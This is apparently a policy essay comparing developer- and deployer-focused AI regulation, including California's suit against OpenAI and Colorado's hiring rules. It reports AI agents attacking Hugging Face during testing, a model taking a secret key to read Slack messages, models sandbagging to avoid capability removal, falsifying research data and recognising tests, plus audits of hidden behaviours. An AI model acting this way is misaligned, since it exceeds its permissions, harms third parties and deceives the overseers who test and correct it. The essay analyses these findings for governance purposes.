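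Bonta's office also seems to have learned more from its investigation than the public has from SB 53. The office served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still accuses the company of withholding details and answering mostly with material it had already published.

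The case could have the deepest kind of effect, because an abatement order requires a defendant to end a nuisance. A court could in principle order OpenAI to secure its test environments or monitor its agents during training. ABC 10 News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, and success on that point alone might change only what OpenAI says. The case is at an early stage, and The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) was still reporting Bonta's account of the allegations on 23 November.

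Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the same court to go much further than the state did and stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

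Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that this suit also relies on the unfair competition law. The plaintiffs claim that practices such as developing superintelligence or having AI systems improve themselves are unlawful. No defendant had responded by 13 November. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. A judge may also hesitate to stop a whole industry's research under a statute about business practices. If the nonprofits won, training would stop entirely, but the filing alone is not evidence of how developers behave.

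### Comparing the routes

The table sorts the responses by the four kinds of effect. It leaves out Canada, where the investigation's subject matter could touch all four.

| Rule or action | Terms | Documents | Product controls | Training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No clear change | New OpenAI framework that names the law | No clear change | No clear change; summaries of internal risks are confidential |
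| RAISE and Illinois acts | No clear change | California's documents largely suffice | No clear change | No clear change |
| AB 2013 | No clear change | Summary required; xAI is contesting it | None required | None required |
| SB 243, alongside private lawsuits | No clear change | Published crisis protocol required | Break reminders, parental controls, age prediction | OpenAI retrained its model for conversations about distress |
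| Attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring | Binding commitments to the states | No clear change | No clear change | Committee's power to halt releases confirmed |
| California's suit against OpenAI | No clear change | Information given to investigators | No ruling | Changes possible; no ruling |
| Nonprofits' suit | No clear change | No clear change | No ruling | Halt sought; no ruling |

Laws that name model developers do more to get them to produce documents, because a developer that knows it is covered doesn't need a vendor to request them. OpenAI wrote a framework for California and the EU within months of their duties starting, but its public documents show nothing comparable from the two years of preparation for Colorado's first act.

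The table doesn't show whether naming the developer in a law is enough to change a model. SB 53 was unlikely to force much retraining because it lets companies write their own standards. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have been a better test, because it would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

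The chatbot record also does not prove that regulating a developer as an operator works better than regulating it as a developer. The chatbot cases involved the deaths of teenagers and a product with hundreds of millions of users. An unfair résumé score attracts far less attention, even when a frontier developer sells the hiring software. Separating the effect of the legal role from the effect of publicity would require a case in which a developer ran its own hiring or lending product under a rule like Colorado's and no scandal preceded any change in its behavior.

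New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's duties on deployers and statutory developers. The shared date will make it harder to tell which law prompted a change. If a frontier developer publishes new documents that month, a section on catastrophic risk would suggest a response to New York's law, while instructions for reviewing a rejected application would suggest a response to Colorado's.

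## Whether deployer rules can carry alignment requirements

An alignment requirement is a legal duty to ensure that a model itself has certain dispositions, such as honesty or staying within its instructions, whoever uses it. OpenAI retrained its model for conversations about distress when it was serving the public directly. But when a vendor and an employer stand between the developer and the person affected, an alignment requirement can reach the developer only through what those customers demand.

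Customers can pass a legal duty about a model's disposition on to its developer only if they can tell whether the model has that disposition, can't easily supply it themselves, can write it into a contract in terms that someone can check, and lose something when it is missing. Hardly any disposition meets all four conditions. Avoiding discrimination largely fails the second, because employers and vendors can measure discrimination and fix much of it without the developer. Honesty usually fails the first, since they often can't recognise a deceptive model, even though they would be unable to fix one themselves.

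### Six properties of a model

The table applies the four conditions to a company like the Denver employer, assuming its vendor helps. The last property is an ability rather than a disposition, but frontier safety laws treat it as a similar kind of risk.

| Property | Can the deployer observe it? | Can it add or repair it? | Can a contract specify it? | Does the deployer lose when it is missing? |
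|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Yes, across many decisions | Largely, through instructions, cut-offs and review | Yes, as a measured ratio | Yes, through lawsuits |
| Factual reliability | Where it can check the answers | Partly, with source documents and checks | Yes, as an error rate on an agreed test | Yes |
| Staying within instructions and permissions | Partly, from records of what the system did | Partly, by limiting access | Yes, as a list of forbidden actions | Yes, if the damage is to its own systems |
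| Openness to human correction | Only in ordinary use | It can stop using the model but not change it | Partly, as a right to stop or roll back | Rarely |
| Absence of deception | Rarely | Slightly, through instructions | Yes, but few could check compliance | Only if someone finds out |
| Absence of dangerous capabilities | Not without specialist tests | Only within its own product | Yes, but other customers are unaffected | Almost never |

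Whether software discriminates can be seen only across many decisions. In the earlier example, eighteen of the thirty applicants whose résumés the recruiter read were under 40 and twelve were over 40. If the software treated the two groups identically, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about a third of the time. A vendor that pooled ten such vacancies would have 180 applicants under 40 and 120 over 40, a split that would almost never occur by chance. The vendor could then rewrite its instructions to the model or remove some information from the résumés, and would need the model developer's help only if that failed. In Laufer and colleagues' formal model, strict rules affect the developer most when its customers can't do the work themselves, so rules against hiring discrimination are unlikely to put much pressure on model developers.

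Factual errors are easier to find one at a time. A vendor can ask the model the same question repeatedly and compare the answers. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, a sign that the model may be inventing things. This method requires no access to the model's internals, but it misses errors the model makes consistently. Fixing errors is harder without that access. Tech Policy Press' *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* points out that customers who reach a model only over the internet can at most fine-tune it, and that paying for each request discourages thorough testing.

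Chaturvedi and colleagues also cite a proof that a well-calibrated model must invent some answers, at a rate that depends on how many facts appeared only once in its training data. A contract can therefore set a maximum error rate but can't sensibly require zero errors. Nearly every customer wants accurate answers, so developers already have commercial reasons to lower the rate, and a Colorado rule would add little pressure. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about an assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, notes that these errors have become less common.

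Staying within permissions looks like the best candidate of the six. It matters most for agents, because they act on a company's systems, and a company whose agent deletes its data has good reason to complain. The deployer's instructions make a large difference. OpenAI reports tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so the rates might differ in real use.

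Rare violations are harder for a deployer to see. OpenAI replayed the last step of 54,218 of its own coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 serious violations, or about one in 1,600. In one, someone had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service without asking and used the key to read Slack messages. A company that ran 100 such tasks a month would average one serious violation every sixteen months. The developer can find dozens in a single study, so it can notice the pattern much more easily. The deployer can still limit an agent's access, but it has less reason to when the likely victims are strangers.

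A model is open to correction if it doesn't resist its developer's attempts to stop, test or retrain it. This is different from a deployer's ability to overrule a score. A recruiter can ignore a score of 61 and interview the applicant anyway, whatever the model is like. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes tests in which GPT-5 deliberately underperformed to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could pursue a long-term goal. More reassuringly, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no sabotage by four models acting as research assistants on safety work in a simulated AI lab. An employer screening warehouse applicants would never see the model in either situation.

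### What testers can detect

Deception is the hardest of the six for a market to punish, because a customer who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. Specialists also struggle to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs, even with ten guesses per run.

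The investigator's success rate rose to 58 per cent with its best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts. Tools that examined a model's internal workings did less well. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and might do better on a stronger one. It reliably found behaviours such as flattery because they showed up in ordinary answers. A vendor would probably notice those too, but could miss a preference that appears only in unusual cases.

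*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which human experts did no better. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their true abilities during tests. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to identify those two, and classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

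The first team had built the models to fool the second, so accidental cases may be easier to catch. Removing the behaviour was also easier than detecting it, because training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both models that were hiding it. But a vendor can do that only if it knows which task to train on and the developer lets it train the model.

Good test results are also hard to interpret. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. But at Astra's highest effort setting, its reasoning mentioned being tested in about half of the samples across Apollo's tests, and Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar conclusion from Apollo about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has found that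 its Mythos 5 model doesn't always mention its awareness of a test, so counting mentions can miss some cases.

Ordinary use provides evidence that can't come from these tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use. By using a model, deployers therefore help show whether it is safe, even if none of them is looking for deception.

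*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that no amount of testing from outside can certify that a model will stay aligned after an update, even a harmless one. A vendor therefore can't treat a passed test of today's model as proof that the version it fine-tunes next month will be aligned. The theorem doesn't show that updates usually cause misalignment.

Deployers have the least reason to act on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rates Astra as able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That ability wouldn't make a résumé screener built on Astra work any worse, and a software company might pay extra for some of the same skills. The screener's vendor can stop its own product from answering questions about hacking, but OpenAI's other customers can still ask Astra. If someone misuses the model, the victims will probably be people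 who never bought anything from the vendor.

### A duty of human review in hiring

If the woman whose application scored 61 asked for a human review in March 2027, Colorado's rules on the reviewer's training, authority and access to information would apply. Those rules are more precise than much of the research literature. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that writers often call for human oversight without saying who reviews, on what evidence or with what authority.

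The reviewer first needs a log of the résumé as the model received it, the vendor's instructions and the score. The vendor can keep most of this itself, but the developer has to supply the exact model version and could also provide the settings that produced the answer and any reasoning the model wrote before it. Vendors that want to offer a proper review therefore have reason to ask developers for better logging, a product control that is fairly easy to provide.

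They also have reason to ask for stable versions. Suppose the reviewer suspects that a three-year career break lowered the woman's score. The vendor could run her résumé through the model twenty times as submitted and twenty times with the dates changed to remove the break. If the averages were 61 and 75, the break lowered her score by about 14 points and kept her below the cut-off, which was about 73.5 in the earlier example. This test works only if the model that scored her in February is still available. Deployers must keep records for three years, but a developer may retire a version well before then.

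The model's own explanation would be a weaker guide. In one of OpenAI's tests, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Its final answers did acknowledge such influences more often than its predecessor's. Similarly, a hiring model could be swayed by signs of an applicant's age but cite a lack of recent experience.

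The review duty comes closest to imposing an alignment requirement here, because only the developer can train a model to report the actual basis of its outputs more faithfully, and a reviewer would benefit from that training. But the comparison of forty scores gives the reviewer much of the same information with only forty requests. As long as vendors have that alternative, few will refuse to buy a model because its explanations are unfaithful.

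The review also corrects individual decisions but leaves the model unchanged. Even if reviewers keep overturning low scores for people with career breaks, the duty doesn't require anyone to tell the developer, and the next applicant with a career break will get the same low score. Reviewing these decisions also doesn't affect how the model behaves as a coding agent, whether it would resist retraining, or whether it can help with a cyberattack.

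### Harm with no deployer

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. A law like Colorado's didn't apply because it covers consequential decisions, such as whether a consumer gets a job, loan or medical care, and the test involved none. Colorado's act also explicitly excludes internal use, but removing that exclusion wouldn't bring training runs or hacking tests under the act, because neither is a consequential decision.

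In response, OpenAI introduced encryption, stricter access controls and monitoring of all work that uses tools for models based on Astra, with staff who can stop a task. A model must also pass alignment tests before OpenAI's own employees can use it widely. These measures are much closer to an alignment requirement than anything in Colorado's act, and they followed an incident that involved no deployer. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low" after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

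Rules on incident reporting only partly fill the gap. SB 53 didn't require a report of the Hugging Face attack, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could go unreported in Europe unless regulators interpret the EU act according to its purpose. It gives two other examples of the risk, an incident involving RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

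A fault that begins inside a company can also reach deployers later. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a developer that uses a misaligned model to build new models or monitor its own security. The problem could then spread to products that don't contain the original model. They accept that a rule on uses could cover some internal activity, such as a developer trading on financial markets with its own model, but argue that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to establish.

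### Uses or developers

People who favour regulating how AI is used point out that the same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* gives the example of a request to write a product review. A model can't distinguish a real customer's request from a spammer's, so it makes more sense for the Federal Trade Commission to pursue the people behind fake reviews than the company that trained the model.

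Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who hits another person with one, but has no special regime for how companies make hammers. Perault points out that fraud and civil rights laws already apply whether or not someone uses AI, and proposes giving prosecutors more technical training to enforce them. He also worries that only large companies could afford the lawyers and engineers that rules on development would require. (Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups.)

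Stoica (2026) adds in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* that no pre-release test can cover every tool and situation a model will encounter. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment that supports this. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its offices, where a second version did much better than the first. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

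Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users can rarely detect or fix properties that come from training. They also argue that regulating uses makes little sense when the danger is an AI system that blackmails or defrauds its own users. That is a good reply to the hammer analogy, which assumes that a tool does what its owner wants. Jeremie Harris made a similar argument to a committee of Canada's House of Commons. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that some risks "irreducibly, come from the model" and that regulating them one application at a time would be a losing game of whac-a-mole. He wanted rules on both models and applications.

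The two sides also disagree about which approach costs more. HB 1709, an early Texas bill, would have required impact assessments for AI with a material effect on decisions such as hiring. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small business might have needed one to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. A rule that applied only to companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research, one of their examples, would exempt that business and nearly all of the startups that Perault wants to protect.

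Ball had earlier favoured regulating conduct over regulating uses of AI, in the 2024 Hyperdimensional post *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. When the law regulates conduct, fraud is illegal whatever tool someone uses, and lawmakers don't have to list what AI may do. He criticised the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work, since a person may lawfully guess a colleague's mood. Samuel Hammond, whose views Ball was disputing, agreed that regulating conduct was better than the EU's approach but replied that this was no argument against singling out frontier labs for oversight. Ball's 2025 paper with Ramakrishnan does single them out, partly so that the public can learn more about the risks.

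Stoica's position is also closer to regulating developers than the title of his piece suggests. He accepts testing before release as a baseline and wants continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave, which would be difficult without developers' cooperation. He has a commercial interest in such assessment, as executive chairman of Arena, a company that evaluates models. He would limit the rules to conduct that is illegal for a human, but even that standard would apply to what OpenAI's agents did during testing, which was to break into another company's computers.

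The argument for regulating uses is strongest for people like the Denver applicant, whose chances depend on instructions and a cut-off that the developer never sees. It is much weaker for deception, resistance to correction and dangerous capabilities, because the deployer lacks the information and the means to fix these problems, and often the motive. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that a few upstream providers have "immense market power" over everyone who builds on their models. A vendor that finds a problem may therefore have no clearly better model to switch to.

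### Designs in between

A state could keep its duties on deployers and connect them to the developer, most simply by requiring flow-down terms in contracts. Colorado could forbid vendors to use a general-purpose model in hiring unless the developer had agreed to keep versions available, give notice of changes, share test results and cooperate with investigations. Health privacy contracts show that such terms can spread through a supply chain, but those contracts mainly govern how companies handle data. To cover a disposition such as honesty, the parties would need a written standard to measure the model against.

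Deployer rules could carry alignment requirements by relying on published model specifications, in which developers describe how they intend their models to behave. Interconnects' *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs* considers making them mandatory. Regulators could then distinguish a model that fails to follow its specification from one that follows it and causes harm anyway. A vendor could promise in its contract that the model meets the specification in, say, 99 per cent of cases on a named test. But the developer would still choose what to put in the specification, and might make it vaguer if contracts became stricter.

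A law could also limit deployers to models that meet a public standard. Someone would have to write the standard, test each version against it and keep a list of those that passed. The federal government tried something similar in July 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Both are dispositions of the model itself, but the order lets suppliers satisfy the neutrality requirement partly through disclosure, for example of a model's system prompt or specifications. If a buyer that large accepts documents as proof, employers in one state are unlikely to get more from suppliers.

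Certification would move the judgement from buyers to specialists. *Liability for Misuse of Models* discusses a plan by Ball in which the government would license private bodies to oversee developers. It would review the licences periodically but leave the bodies largely free to choose their methods. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports the general idea as long as AI remains an ordinary commercial market, but sees limits to it for transformative systems and for AI that governments treat as a security matter.

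A proposal in Lawfare would go further and make every frontier developer join a self-regulatory organisation whose rules have the force of law. Its critics expect that either the industry would capture the organisation or the rules would stifle development. The proposal tries to address both concerns through careful design of the organisation's governance and its relationship with a supervising agency. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, identifies the gap such a body would have to fill, which is that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

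A certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it. In *AuditBench*, an investigator with the best tool still missed the hidden behaviour in 42 per cent of runs. Certifiers can also do worse than the available methods allow, as in New York City, where one auditor used randomly generated scores. A certificate for non-discrimination or factual accuracy would be more reliable than one for honesty, and any of them would need renewal after a significant update.

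Insurers could impose conditions without a new public body. Many already require multi-factor authentication before they sell cyber insurance. An insurer of hiring software could similarly require pooled bias tests and fixed model versions. It would need enough claims to estimate the risk and a way to identify safer models. It might get both for discrimination, but it has little claims history for models that resist correction, and the employer's policy wouldn't cover an attack on someone unconnected to the employer. No insurer appears to have made a frontier developer change how it trains a model.

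Joint duties would make each company responsible for what it knows and controls. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* favours dividing responsibility because placing all of it on one party makes that party liable for things it doesn't know about. In the Denver case, the developer could be required to report known failures, test whether identical résumés get different results, and keep old versions available. The vendor would test the finished product, and the employer would be responsible for its cut-off and its reviews. A regulator could enforce the developer's duties directly, without relying on a small vendor to press its main supplier.

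The EU AI Act is the largest attempt at joint duties, but it can't yet show whether they work for hiring. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The paper also doubts that requiring providers to disclose information to deployers solves the problem of "many hands", in which so many companies contribute to a system that none is clearly responsible. A joint duty that begins at deployment still comes too late for an attack during testing, so the developer's share would have to include duties that apply before it has any customers.
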